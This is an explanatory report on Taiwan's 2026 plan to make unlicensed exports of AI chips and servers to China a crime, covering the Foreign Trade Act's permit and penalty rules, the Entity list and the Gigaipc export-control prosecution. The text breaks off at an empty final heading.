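# Taiwan's plan to make unauthorized AI chip and server exports to China a crime

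## What Taiwan announced and where the plan stands

Taiwan's government plans to make it a crime to ship advanced AI hardware to China without a permit. Kung Ming-hsin, head of the Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA), which is in charge of Taiwan's export controls, confirmed the plan in an interview Bloomberg published on October 16, 2026. The ministry would add AI servers and advanced chips to Taiwan's list of controlled goods, and anyone who sent them to China without a permit could face up to five years in prison. The plan is not yet in force. On December 6 the ministry said it was still reviewing how to expand the controls, and it gave no date.

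### The hardware and where it comes from

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. In the debate over exports to China, the term refers to the most powerful of these processors, which fall under American export controls, such as the B300 from the US company Nvidia. Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* explains that Nvidia first designed its chips to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, and that their capacity to process huge amounts of data later made them useful for AI. An AI server is a computer that holds several AI chips and is built for data centers, whose operators install such servers by the thousands.

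Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips that Nvidia designs. Taiwan is home to the vast majority of the world's AI chip manufacturing and to many of the companies that assemble Nvidia's processors into servers, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Taipei Times. A server containing an American chip may therefore reach a customer in a third country without ever passing through the United States, so Taiwanese customs officers are best placed to stop it. The same industry has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth-largest in the world, which helps explain why leaders in Taipei have been uneasy about restricting it.

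### What Taiwanese law lacked

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods abroad, or to certain places or buyers, without the government's permission. Exporters can apply for that permission, and officials can ask who the end user is, meaning the person or organization that will use the goods.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to keep the Chinese government from using them to gain a military edge. A company that wants to send a server with advanced Nvidia chips from Taiwan to China needs a US license.

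As the Taipei Times story explains, Taiwan did not treat an unauthorized export of AI chips to China as a crime in itself. Its Foreign Trade Act forbids exporting certain goods, called strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), without a permit. In June 2025 the government also barred Taiwanese firms from doing business with the Chinese electronics maker Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without permission. Officials could warn a would-be seller of AI chips that a deal might break American rules. If the seller went ahead, prosecutors had to show that the seller had broken some other Taiwanese law, which can be harder to prove and limits the cases they can bring. When the authorities made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, in May 2026, they accused the suspects of falsifying documents.

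Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Transshipment means moving goods to their final destination through a third country or port. It is an ordinary part of sea and air freight and is a problem only when it is used to hide where the goods are going. Smugglers can combine the two. In the May case, the authorities suspected that at least one batch of servers had gone through Japan to Hong Kong.

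### From the June reports to the October interview

The first public sign of a change came on June 9, 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Taipei was considering much stricter export controls as part of its trade talks with Washington. Unnamed sources familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the controls would cover sales to every customer in China, not only to companies Taiwan had already blacklisted. Such a rule would allow Taiwan to prosecute the smuggling of AI chips to China as a crime for the first time.

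According to *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, the ministry responded the same evening that it would keep strengthening its management of SHTC, in line with international trends and to protect national security. It also said that Taiwan and the United States were discussing controls on high-end chips. The ministry's response did not confirm the reported scope.

The ministry published an updated Entity list along with its reply, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). Taiwan's list names the foreign companies and organizations to which exporters may not send SHTC without a permit. Adding names to it is a much smaller step than the one Bloomberg had described, since a smuggler can find or set up a buyer that is not listed.

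Eight days later, Kung faced questions at a budget meeting of the legislature's economics committee, where some members called for tighter controls after the suspected diversion to China of servers made by the American company Super Micro. According to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026), Kung said that the ministry had begun amending the relevant laws and would move quickly. But the changes also involved the national security authorities, the National Science and Technology Council and the Ministry of Finance, so nothing would be final until those bodies had discussed them. The need for their agreement is the only official explanation from that period for why a change the minister called urgent might take time.

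In July the legislature's legal bureau, which advises its members, urged that controls on SHTC apply earlier to stop goods from leaving by a roundabout route, as reported in *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026) by 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times. The bureau's advice does not bind the ministry.

Kung gave his interview to Bloomberg on October 12, four days before it appeared. According to a summary in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報), *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026), Kung confirmed that Taiwan plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, and that once the measure takes effect, shipping the restricted hardware to China will violate the Foreign Trade Act and be a criminal offense. He did not say when the measure would take effect.

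The prison term in the headlines comes from the Act. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gives the penalty as up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, and attributes these figures to the law rather than to Kung.

Kung's reason was a trade deal. "Some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones," he said, because Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), which it signed with the United States in February 2026 and which sets a 15% US tariff on Taiwanese goods. His wording does not commit Taiwan to copying the whole American list or following each change Washington makes to it, so the promise is looser than many of the headlines suggested. In June the ministry had spoken of national security and international trends, whereas Kung now emphasized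 an obligation to one trading partner.

Kung's plan for creating a new offense also seems to have become simpler. In June he talked about amending laws, but in October he talked about adding goods to a list and cited the Foreign Trade Act as the law an exporter would violate. The government could do both, but the October approach depends less on the legislature. If the Act already makes it a crime to send certain listed goods to certain destinations without a permit, the ministry can create the offense by changing the list.

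### After the interview

On November 4, Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. This was more specific than Kung, who had spoken only of American measures in general. Like Kung, Chuang tied the change to the ART, and described the purpose as keeping Taiwan from becoming a loophole for transshipment.

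The ministry made its next public statement on Sunday, December 6, two days after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan to check that they complied with US rules. The ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips," in accordance with Taiwanese law and the ART. It did not explain what the expansion would involve. The ministry did not respond to questions from the news agency AFP, according to AFP's report in Hürriyet Daily News.

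*Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the statement. The ministry said it was discussing the planned controls with companies. It said it was also working with US authorities to investigate high-end AI servers that may have reached China illegally through third countries, and helping prosecutors with several cases already under judicial investigation, though it did not say which. During the year it had held 18 sessions to remind businesses to follow both Taiwanese and foreign export rules and to check who their customers are. Taiwan can carry out these sessions and investigations under existing law, without the new controls.

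It is hard to tell from the statement whether the plan had advanced since October, because "reviewing supporting measures" could describe either a government drafting detailed rules for a settled policy or one whose ministries have not yet agreed. Eight weeks after Kung's interview, the ministry offered no firmer commitment than he had, and no draft notice, list of items or effective date had appeared in press coverage by December 7. Until the ministry publishes a list, Taiwanese exporters cannot check whether the plan covers their products.

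Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on the Monday after the statement, and TSMC's shares fell by about as much. *Taïwan envisage de plus stricts contrôles à l'exportation des puces* (2026), an AFP report published by Noovo Info in French, attributes the drop to the ministry's announcement. That explanation is doubtful, because the plan had been public since October and investors had other news to react to besides a sentence about a review. As Stan notes, Monday was also the first day of trading in Taipei since Nvidia's disclosure, which came in the same filing as news of a delayed quarterly report and a board investigation into possible breaches of export rules.

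### What is official and what is not

Kung and his ministry have said on the record only that Taiwan plans to list AI servers and advanced chips, that shipping them to China in breach of the new controls would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, and that the ART is a reason for the change. Nieuws.nl's *Taiwan beperkt export AI-chips naar China* (2026), a Dutch version of Bloomberg's wire story, also attributes the planned listing to Kung by name.

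The evidence is weaker for the claim that the controls would cover every customer in China. It comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said in June and again in October that the restrictions might extend beyond blacklisted companies such as Huawei and SMIC. The second report may not be independent confirmation, since both come from the same news organization and may well rest on the same people. Kung's remarks lend the claim some support because he spoke of shipments to China, and a rule for named companies alone would not need to be described by destination. But he has not said outright that no Chinese buyer would be exempt.

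One of the people who spoke to Bloomberg in June said Taiwan was likely to restrict chips with processing power above a certain threshold, much as the US does, but nobody has given a figure. Using the US threshold would make the two systems easy to run side by side. If Taiwan set a higher one, some chips that need a US license would fall outside its criminal law. The same person said Taiwan had broadly agreed to follow the US approach but had not entirely decided how far to go, and that details remained to be settled before senior officials on both sides could approve a deal.

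Kung named servers in October. The December statement, as AFP quoted it, referred to expanding controls on "advanced chips" and mentioned servers only as the goods that smugglers were moving, although in Stan's account the study also covers other high-tech goods. Nothing suggests that the ministry has dropped servers, and it would be odd if it had, since its own investigators have been pursuing server shipments. The exact description of the goods will matter because exporters have to know whether a control applies to the chip, to the finished computer containing it, or to both.

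It is also unclear how the ministry would decide on applications. A permit requirement can work almost as a ban or as a form of registration, depending on how many requests officials grant. The United States allows some sales to China under license, so Taiwan will have to decide whether to automatically grant permits for shipments the Americans have approved.

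## Controlled goods, restricted regions and listed buyers

In Taiwan, an exporter's obligations depend on whether the item counts as SHTC, whether the destination is a restricted region for that item, and whether the buyer is on the Entity list. A company that exports SHTC without a permit breaks the law wherever the goods go, but it commits a crime only if they go to a restricted region. China is a restricted region for some chipmaking machines but not for AI chips or AI servers, and the October plan would change that.

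### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019, official English text) sets the basic rules. Nobody may export SHTC to any destination without authorization. Exporters must truthfully declare the goods' end use and end user, and they need approval to change either. A company that brings SHTC into Taiwan under an import permit also needs approval to substitute another importer or send the goods on to a third country.

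Article 13 also covers some goods that only pass through Taiwan. Without authorization, shippers may not move certain SHTC through a Taiwanese commercial port on the way to a restricted region, or store them in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone. Customs officers can detain the cargo. This rule could matter for AI hardware because a server assembled in Southeast Asia could change ships in Kaohsiung on its way to Shanghai. But the rule applies only to goods the ministry has specifically designated, so listing AI servers as controlled exports would not necessarily cover servers in transit.

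The ministry specifies the controlled goods and restricted regions, which Article 13 does not list, and must publish its decisions in the government gazette and on its website.

### How exporters get a permit

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) set out how exporters get a permit. An exporter applies to the ministry's International Trade Administration with the transaction documents and evidence of the end use. Either a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the foreign importer or end user is enough. A permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. The agency can extend this to two years for regular customers in non-restricted regions, or for exports to countries that belong to all four of the main international export control groups. One of the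 four is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

A company can apply for a three-year permit covering many countries, buyers and end users at once if the agency has approved its internal compliance program (its own procedures for checking customers and shipments). The company must submit a review of those procedures every year by March 31, and it loses both its approved status and its permit if it breaks the SHTC rules. The article on three-year permits does not exclude restricted regions, so the ministry would have to decide whether such a permit could include China.

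An exporter that imported the goods from a country that requires approval for re-export must attach that country's approval to its Taiwanese application. Companies with an approved compliance program only have to keep the approval on file when they apply for a three-year permit. A Taiwanese permit for a server imported from the United States could therefore depend on a US license. It is less clear that the rule covers an Nvidia chip that TSMC made in Taiwan, since it may never have been imported.

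Exporters shipping to a non-restricted region can leave out the end-use assurance if the importer and end user is a government agency, a university or an academic institution, although officials can still ask for other documents. Since China counts as non-restricted for most goods, this exemption seems to extend to Chinese universities and government agencies. It would no longer apply to AI servers if China became a restricted region for them.

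It is unclear what officials would look for when reviewing an application to export an AI server. In November 2025, a ministry official told the Taipei Times that the ministry grants permits only after confirming that the goods would not help spread weapons of mass destruction. American concerns about AI chips extend beyond such weapons. Article 13 includes national security and international agreements among its purposes, so the ministry could apply a different standard, but it has not said what that would be.

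### Whether AI chips are already controlled

Kung's plan to list AI servers and advanced chips sounds as if none of them are controlled now. The position is probably more complicated.

Taiwan has treated some chips as SHTC for years. Hanham, Dill and colleagues (2017) found in *Taiwan's Export Control System* that integrated circuits made up about 93% of the country's SHTC exports by value in 2015, or $9.2 billion. Taiwan does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its own lists include the items that Wassenaar and similar groups control, and it has adopted the European Union's dual-use list. The resulting Taiwanese list has categories for electronics and computers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan issues list of Russia related export controls*. Whether a particular product needs a permit depends on the technical description in each entry, not on the category heading.

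A June 2026 report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！*, suggests that Taiwan controls at least some of the relevant chips. It says that anyone who smuggled high-end dual-use chips to China in breach of the Foreign Trade Act would face only a fine, because China was not a restricted region for those chips. The Act's fine for unauthorized exports to places that aren't restricted regions applies only to SHTC, so this explanation makes sense only if the chips already count as SHTC. But Bloomberg reported that officials could do little more than warn sellers, which suggests that they had no permit requirement of their own to enforce.

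Kung may have been talking about a narrower list. Besides its general list of SHTC, the ministry specifies the goods for which China is a restricted region. Some AI chips could be on the general list but not on the list for China. Adding them to the list for China would not change the permit requirement, but it would make exporting them there without a permit a crime.

If AI servers are on neither list, the ministry would have to add them to both. Taiwanese companies would then need permits to send servers to Japan, Germany or anywhere else, unless a waiver applied. That would be a much bigger change for the industry. The ministry has not made clear which of these it intends.

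### Why China is a restricted region only for chipmaking machines

Until 2012 China was a restricted region for all SHTC, along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria. In May 2012 the ministry proposed to treat China as a non-restricted region except for 12 types of equipment for making semiconductor wafers (Shih, 2012, *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*). The 12 types included lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, etching machines and ion implanters. Under the proposal, employees who exported anything else on the SHTC list to China without a permit would no longer risk prison.

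Officials said that local firms had long asked for the change. They also argued that other major jurisdictions, including the US, the EU and Japan, treated China differently from Iran and North Korea, and that stricter rules would put Taiwanese companies at a disadvantage. Jeremy Shen of the trade bureau's export control task force denied that the change loosened the system, saying exporters would still need permits for the same goods. He was right about the permits but understated how the change affected the consequences of shipping without one.

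Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), offered another explanation when he questioned Kung in June 2026. He said Taiwanese companies used to send chips to China for assembly into products that were then sold in the United States, so there was little reason to restrict the chips. Taiwan instead wanted to keep China from gaining the ability to make wafers, he said. Chung is a politician who wants to change the policy, but his explanation is consistent with the goods Taiwan chose to control. The old reasoning doesn't apply well to AI servers, because a Chinese buyer can use them directly in a data center.

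The ministry adopted the 2012 proposal, and it still applies. Taiwan's Public Television Service (PTS) reported on November 2, 2026, in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, that the controls for China cover only 12 categories of wafer-making equipment and leave out integrated circuits and key wafer materials. Chung told the legislature in July that the list for other restricted regions has more than ten thousand items, according to the Central News Agency. Those regions have changed somewhat since 2012. IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2024) lists China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Sudan as destinations subject to Taiwan's controls.

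A Taiwanese company therefore commits a crime if it sends an etching machine to China without a permit, but not if it sends a container of the most advanced AI processors, at least under the export control provisions.

In June, Kung defended the existing rules by saying that Taiwan based them on the Wassenaar Arrangement. But in July, he told legislators that the international situation had changed and that the ministry would re-examine the 12 categories and add to them as needed.

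A new notice should also state whether "China" includes Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory. Hong Kong was one of the main destinations for Taiwan's SHTC exports in 2012, and investigators in the May smuggling case suspected that some of the servers had gone there.

### The Entity list, Huawei and SMIC

The Entity list covers buyers wherever they are. On June 10, 2025, the trade administration published an update placing 601 entities on it, including Huawei and SMIC, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the new version was on the agency's website that Saturday and also named several of the two companies' subsidiaries. The ministry did not publicize the change at first, but it issued a statement that Sunday.

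WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) gives the list's new total as 10,844 companies, organizations and individuals. The additions came from Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar as well as China, and the ministry said it had relied mainly on lists from the United Nations Security Council and friendly governments. The Taliban and al-Qaeda are also on the list. Huawei and SMIC were added in what looked like a large routine update, although they matter far more to Taiwan's chip industry than most of the other names.

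Reports differ on which exports to listed entities need approval. The Taipei Times says companies need approval to ship anything to them, and AP's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) refers simply to "goods." MLex, summarizing the official statement, says exporters need a permit for "controlled items."

The difference matters because Article 13 already requires a permit to send controlled items to anybody. If a listing applies only to those items, it mainly alerts exporters and officials to a risky buyer and rules out a waiver that some exports to the United States and Japan would otherwise get. The wider reading would make the list more restrictive, and it has some support in older rules. Hanham and colleagues explain that since 2004 Taiwan has had a "catch-all" control, which treats unlisted goods as SHTC if officials suspect that the end user or end use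 involves weapons of mass destruction. The ministry described the 2025 additions as entities allegedly involved in weapons proliferation, so it could use the catch-all control to require permits for even ordinary goods sent to them.

On either reading, the Entity list does not determine whether an unauthorized export is a crime. The Act's penalty provisions distinguish between destinations and do not mention listed buyers. A company that ships an AI server to Huawei in China without a permit faces an administrative penalty, because China is not a restricted region for servers.

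In June 2026, Chung asked the ministry whether the Super Micro servers had been going to Huawei or SMIC, and the ministry said they had not, SETN reported. The case showed the weakness of relying on named buyers, because listing Huawei and SMIC, the most prominent names, did not help. If the control covered all of China, an exporter would need a permit for any Chinese buyer, and prosecutors would not have to connect the buyer to a listed company.

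A control on AI chip and server exports to China would also cover buyers whom nobody suspects, such as a Taiwanese manufacturer's own factory there, and the ministry would have to process their applications. It would not cover a listed company's subsidiary in a third country. The Entity list can cover that subsidiary by naming it, so the list would still be useful to Taiwan after the plan took effect.

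### A ministry notice or a new law

Under the Act, the ministry could apparently create the offense by changing its list, without the amendments Kung mentioned in June. The Act's criminal provision applies to unauthorized exports of SHTC to restricted regions, and Article 13 lets the ministry announce which goods and regions are covered.

In 2012 the ministry used this power in the opposite direction, removing criminal liability for most SHTC exports to China by revising a notice. The Act's amendment record lists changes in 2011 and 2013 but none in 2012. If the ministry could remove the liability without the legislature, it should be able to restore it the same way.

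The Act provides other ways to restrict trade with a country, but none would create the offense Kung described. Articles 5 and 6 let the government limit trade on national security grounds, subject to ratification by the legislature. Article 11 allows restrictions based on trade agreements, and the plan grew out of one. Breaking any of these restrictions leads only to administrative penalties. Making shipments punishable by prison therefore requires using Article 13 or passing new legislation.

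DPP legislators have proposed adding an article to the Act. In July, SETN reported, Chung suggested a clause that would forbid exporting specified integrated circuits, and products made with them, to China without a permit. He modeled it on Article 13-1, which forbids exporting endangered wildlife without authorization. By November the proposal had become a draft Article 13-2 covering certain chips, key wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment.

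The bill would go further than a notice could. Sputnik's *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of Taiwanese press reports, says the bill would raise the maximum prison term to ten years and cover goods resold or transshipped to China through other countries or territories. PTS adds that it would make confiscation of the illegal profits mandatory. A rule in the Act would also be harder for a later minister to reverse than a notice.

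The International Trade Administration replied that the Act already lets it announce controlled goods and regions. It said it was studying wider semiconductor controls on that basis and respected the legislature's right to amend the law. Sputnik alone would be a weak source for this, but PTS, in its report on the legislature's November 2 hearing, also says the ministry is working under the existing Act.

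Some of the academics at the hearing also preferred a notice. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, said that the ministry could achieve the bill's aims by expanding its lists and creating a separate one of high-tech goods for mainland China. Taiwan drew up a similar list for Russia and Belarus in 2022, which covers goods beyond those on the general dual-use list, according to Global Sanctions. Others at the hearing argued that notices are easier to update than laws. Wang Kuo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research wanted rules that could respond more quickly to changes in the semiconductor supply chain.

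A notice is also easier politically. Two opposition parties together hold a majority in the legislature, so the DPP's bill would need opposition votes. Kung's June remarks may have referred to this kind of amendment, or he may have used "laws" loosely to include the ministry's own rules. The evidence since October suggests that a notice is the main route and the bill a possible addition.

Issuing a notice can still take time. When the ministry proposed in November 2025 to add 18 items to its control lists, covering quantum computers, advanced semiconductor equipment and 3D printing, it gave interested parties 60 days to comment, as BusinessWorld's *Taiwan to further tighten export controls for dual-use technology* (2025) describes. The ministry then planned to review the lists again and issue a final notice before the changes took effect. If it published a draft on AI servers in the second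 week of December 2026 and followed the same timetable, the controls could not take effect before February 2027.

However, the ministry may be able to move faster. Article 13 sets no consultation period, and the 2012 revision was due to take effect less than a week after the ministry published it. The Act does require consultation with other ministries on matters within their authority, so the delay Kung warned of in June could affect a notice as well as a bill.

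### One server, three buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese company exports an AI server containing several Nvidia B300 chips. Suppose also that the plan makes AI servers SHTC, if they are not already, and makes China a restricted region for them. The table shows how the three tests apply if the buyer is Huawei, a Shanghai company that is not on the Entity list, or a company in Japan that is not on the list either.

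| Buyer | Under the present rules | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, in China | Permit needed if the server is SHTC, and possibly even if it is not; administrative penalty for shipping without one | Permit needed; shipping without one is a crime |
| Unlisted company in Shanghai | Permit needed if the server is SHTC; administrative penalty for shipping without one | Permit needed; shipping without one is a crime |
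| Unlisted company in Japan | Permit needed if the server is SHTC, unless a waiver applies; administrative penalty for shipping without one | Permit needed, unless a waiver applies; administrative penalty for shipping without one |

The plan would make the most difference to sales to the Shanghai company. At present its supplier may not need a Taiwanese permit, and faces an administrative penalty at worst. Under the plan, the supplier would be in the same legal position as one that sold to Huawei. The Entity list would still matter when officials decide on permits, since they would presumably be much less willing to approve a sale to Huawei.

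Whether a sale to the Japanese company needs a permit depends on the exporter. Japan belongs to all four export control groups, so an ordinary exporter could get a two-year permit. If the exporter has an approved compliance program, the regulations allow the ministry to waive the permit for Japan once the exporter has checked that the buyer is not on the Entity list. A large server maker with that waiver could ship to Japan without any Taiwanese official reviewing the sale, even though Japan was on the suspected smuggling route in the May case.

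## From administrative fine to prison term

Kung's plan would extend an existing crime under the Foreign Trade Act to cover AI servers bound for China, without changing the maximum sentence. The Act currently allows at most an administrative penalty for such a shipment, meaning a fine or trading suspension that a government agency imposes without a criminal trial.

### The penalty articles side by side

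| Article | Conduct | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Exporting SHTC to a restricted region without a permit; diverting an import to a restricted region before it reaches Taiwan; switching imported SHTC to weapons production without approval | Up to five years in prison or a short period of detention, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both; a separate fine for the company | Criminal court |
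| 27-1 | The same conduct | Suspension from trading for one month to one year, or loss of trading registration | International Trade Administration |
| 27-2 | Exporting SHTC anywhere else without a permit; diverting an import anywhere else; switching imported SHTC to a different non-weapons use or user without approval | Fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspension for one month to one year, or loss of registration | International Trade Administration |
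| 28 | Breaking the terms of a permit; getting a permit by false statements; refusing an inspection; defying trade restrictions made under Articles 5, 6 or 11 | Warning, fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, or suspension; loss of registration for most serious violations | International Trade Administration |

The maximum fine is NT$3 million (about $92,500) whether or not the goods go to a restricted region. Moving AI servers from Article 27-2 to Article 27 would therefore add the risk of prison without raising the limit on the company's fine.

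Criminalizing unauthorized exports would also make a trading suspension harder to avoid. Under Article 27-2 the agency can impose only a fine, but under Article 27-1 it "shall" suspend the company or cancel its registration. For a large server maker, a year without exports would cost far more than NT$3 million. However, under Article 31 a suspended company may complete deals it made before the suspension if the agency verifies them, so a company with many outstanding orders could keep shipping for months.

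Article 27-2 sets an administrative fine for diverting imported goods for purposes other than weapons, according to the official Chinese text of the 2019 amendment. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' English text mistakenly applies that fine to switching imported goods to weapons production, which Article 27 already treats as a crime. If AI servers are SHTC, a company that imports them for its own data center and resells them within Taiwan without approval would normally risk only an administrative penalty.

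The legislature last amended these articles in December 2019, when it raised the maximum criminal fine from NT$1.5 million to NT$3 million but did not change the prison term. The ministry's English text lists no later amendment, and the penalties Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 match the 2019 figures.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

On January 14, 2025, the Taiwan High Court upheld the conviction of Gigaipc, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, in an Article 27 case about computers sold to Iran.

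In December 2018 a Gigaipc sales manager tried to ship an order to a company in Isfahan, Iran. A customs officer checked the product catalogues and found that two of the items, declared as display panels, had computers built into them. Both items were on Taiwan's list of sensitive goods for Iran and needed a permit, so Gigaipc withdrew the shipment. The manager then wrote a new order naming a Hong Kong logistics company as the buyer. About a week later the same goods left Taiwan without difficulty, because Hong Kong was not a restricted region.

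For a conviction, prosecutors have to show that the accused exported SHTC, that the goods were bound for a restricted region, that nobody had obtained a permit, and that the accused acted intentionally. The missing permit is the easiest to prove because the trade agency keeps the records. The other three elements were all in dispute in the Gigaipc case.

Gigaipc's lawyers argued that the computers were not SHTC, citing a 2022 appraisal for the ministry which said that a product with the same specifications was not on Taiwan's export control list. The court found that four lists counted, including the Iran list, and that the appraisers had checked only the list of dual-use goods. A similar argument could arise over AI servers if the ministry puts them on a separate list for China. Since February 2024, customs officers have had a database of past appraisals to help them classify goods, according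 to an April 2026 document from the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog.

The lawyers also argued that the crime required the goods to arrive in Iran, and that the evidence showed only that they had reached Hong Kong. The court disagreed, reasoning that the Act's wording, 輸往, means to ship toward a place, and that customs clearance is the last point at which Taiwan can stop an export. In its view, the exporter only has to send the goods off with a restricted region as their destination. If courts follow this reading, a server sent to China through Japan would fall under Article 27 as long as the exporter knew where it was going, even if investigators lost track of it in Japan.

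By the same reasoning, Article 27 may not cover servers that never leave Taiwan. It has no clause on attempts, and Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes an attempt only where a law expressly says so. If police find undeclared servers in a warehouse the day before shipment, prosecutors might need a different charge.

Intent is likely to be the hardest part to prove. The High Court accepted that the manager did not know the computers were controlled when Gigaipc made its first two customs declarations. It based the conviction on what happened after December 18, when colleagues passed on the customs officer's finding. In a group chat with the buyer's Hong Kong forwarder, the manager explained that the goods had to come back to Gigaipc first because sending them straight from customs to Hong Kong and then to Iran would leave a record. Messages to friends showed that the manager knew the goods were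 going on to Iran.

Few smugglers will write down so much. Intent is harder to prove when a seller never asks where the servers are going, although Taiwanese law also counts foreseeing a result and accepting it as intent.

Administrative penalties do not require intent, because Taiwan's Administrative Penalty Act also lets agencies punish negligence. But the plan could stop the agency from fining companies that carelessly send AI servers to China. Article 27-2 allows fines only for exports to places that are not restricted regions, so it would no longer apply once China became a restricted region for those servers. Such a company would not have committed the crime either, since Article 27 does not cover negligence. The agency might still be able to suspend the company's trading under Article 27-1, but it is unclear whether that article covers unintentional violations. The ministry may need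 to address this gap when it writes the new rules.

### Whether a ministry notice can define a crime

Gigaipc also challenged the law itself, arguing that Articles 13 and 27 were too vague because the legislature had let the ministry decide which goods and destinations the prison penalty covered. Its lawyers relied on an earlier constitutional ruling, Interpretation No. 680, which struck down part of Taiwan's anti-smuggling law for letting the cabinet decide what counted as contraband.

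The High Court distinguished Article 13 from the anti-smuggling law, which did not specify why the cabinet was controlling goods or what kinds it could choose. Article 13 gives its purposes and applies only to strategic high-tech goods. The court said readers could foresee that the controls would cover weapons, parts or equipment for making them, and goods connected with making or operating them.

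The first person charged over AI servers would probably try this argument again, with a somewhat stronger case. An AI server can support military work, but most buyers want one for ordinary commercial computing, so the connection with weapons is less obvious than in the court's description. But the court applied that description to industrial panel computers, which are not weapons either. It also said that people could expect the list to change with international agreements and geopolitics. The argument would therefore be more likely to fail than succeed, though the judgment was open to appeal and the Supreme Court could take a different view.

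### Who can be charged

Article 27 applies to the person who commits the offense, who could be a company's legal representative, an agent or an ordinary employee. If that person was acting in the course of business, the company or individual they work for can also be fined up to NT$3 million.

In the Gigaipc case the High Court held that a company is liable for an employee's crime only if the company itself was at fault, usually by failing to supervise its staff. The court said good supervision would involve training employees to recognize controlled goods, dividing tasks so that colleagues can catch each other's mistakes, checking deals while they are under way, and rewarding or disciplining staff afterwards. A company that has such a system and uses it in practice has a defense even if an employee breaks the law.

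Gigaipc could not show that it had one. The manager could approve orders of up to 100 units without anyone else's approval, and the general manager usually signed the paperwork after the goods had left. The general manager was also copied on an email about putting a planned appraisal of the goods on hold, but did not follow up. When the trial court asked about training and export checks, the company's representative said that hackers had locked more than 100 gigabytes of its data.

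An order limit like Gigaipc's would be a serious weakness in a company selling AI servers, because a single employee could approve an order for 50 servers, worth hundreds of millions of Taiwan dollars, without asking a superior.

The court left Gigaipc's fine at NT$500,000, a third of the maximum at the time. Prosecutors had asked for the full NT$1.5 million, which they called trivial for a group of Gigabyte's size. The judges took into account that Gigaipc had bought the computers from another manufacturer and that the quantity and value were tiny by the standards of international trade, but neither point would help a company that assembled the AI servers itself.

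### What criminal investigators can do that the trade agency cannot

Article 24 lets the trade agency ask exporters for business documents and inspect their operations. A company that refuses risks a fine or suspension under Article 28. These powers work well enough when companies keep honest records, but the agency depends heavily on what exporters choose to hand over.

Prosecutors can ask a court for a search warrant and, in some circumstances, for permission to hold a suspect before trial. They can seize phones and computers and question employees separately.

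In the Gigaipc case, the trade agency decided on January 30, 2019 not to penalize the company for its December 17 customs declaration, which it considered a first and minor violation. By then the goods had already gone to Hong Kong. The High Court later found that company staff had coordinated what to tell the agency. Investigators from the Ministry of Justice seized a notebook, a laptop and two phones from the manager, and prosecutors used private messages to show where the goods were really going. The agency's decision covered only the declaration that customs had stopped, so it did not clear Gigaipc of the later shipment.

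Investigators can already use these powers when they suspect another crime, such as document forgery, so the plan would add less than this comparison suggests. Under the plan, they could open a criminal investigation based solely on evidence that someone had knowingly exported a server to China without a permit, even if every document was accurate.

### Why the new listing could not cover earlier shipments

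Under Article 2 of Taiwan's Criminal Code, a court judges a defendant by the law in force at the time of the act unless a later law is more favorable to the defendant. The High Court applied this rule to Gigaipc's fine. Because the shipment took place in 2018 and the legislature did not raise the maximum until December 2019, the court used the old maximum of NT$1.5 million.

Under the same principle, prosecutors could not use a 2027 listing to charge someone under Article 27 for sending AI servers to China in 2026. The rules in force when those servers left Taiwan, including the forgery laws, would still apply.

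Whether a shipment needs a permit depends on when the goods are exported, not when the seller signs the contract. A company that agreed in November 2026 to supply a Chinese customer would need a permit for any servers it shipped after the listing took effect, unless the ministry made an exception for existing contracts. Article 31 lets companies finish old deals during a trading suspension, but it does not exempt them from the permit requirement. Server makers with orders from China therefore have a strong interest in how much notice the ministry gives.

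### Fifty servers without a permit

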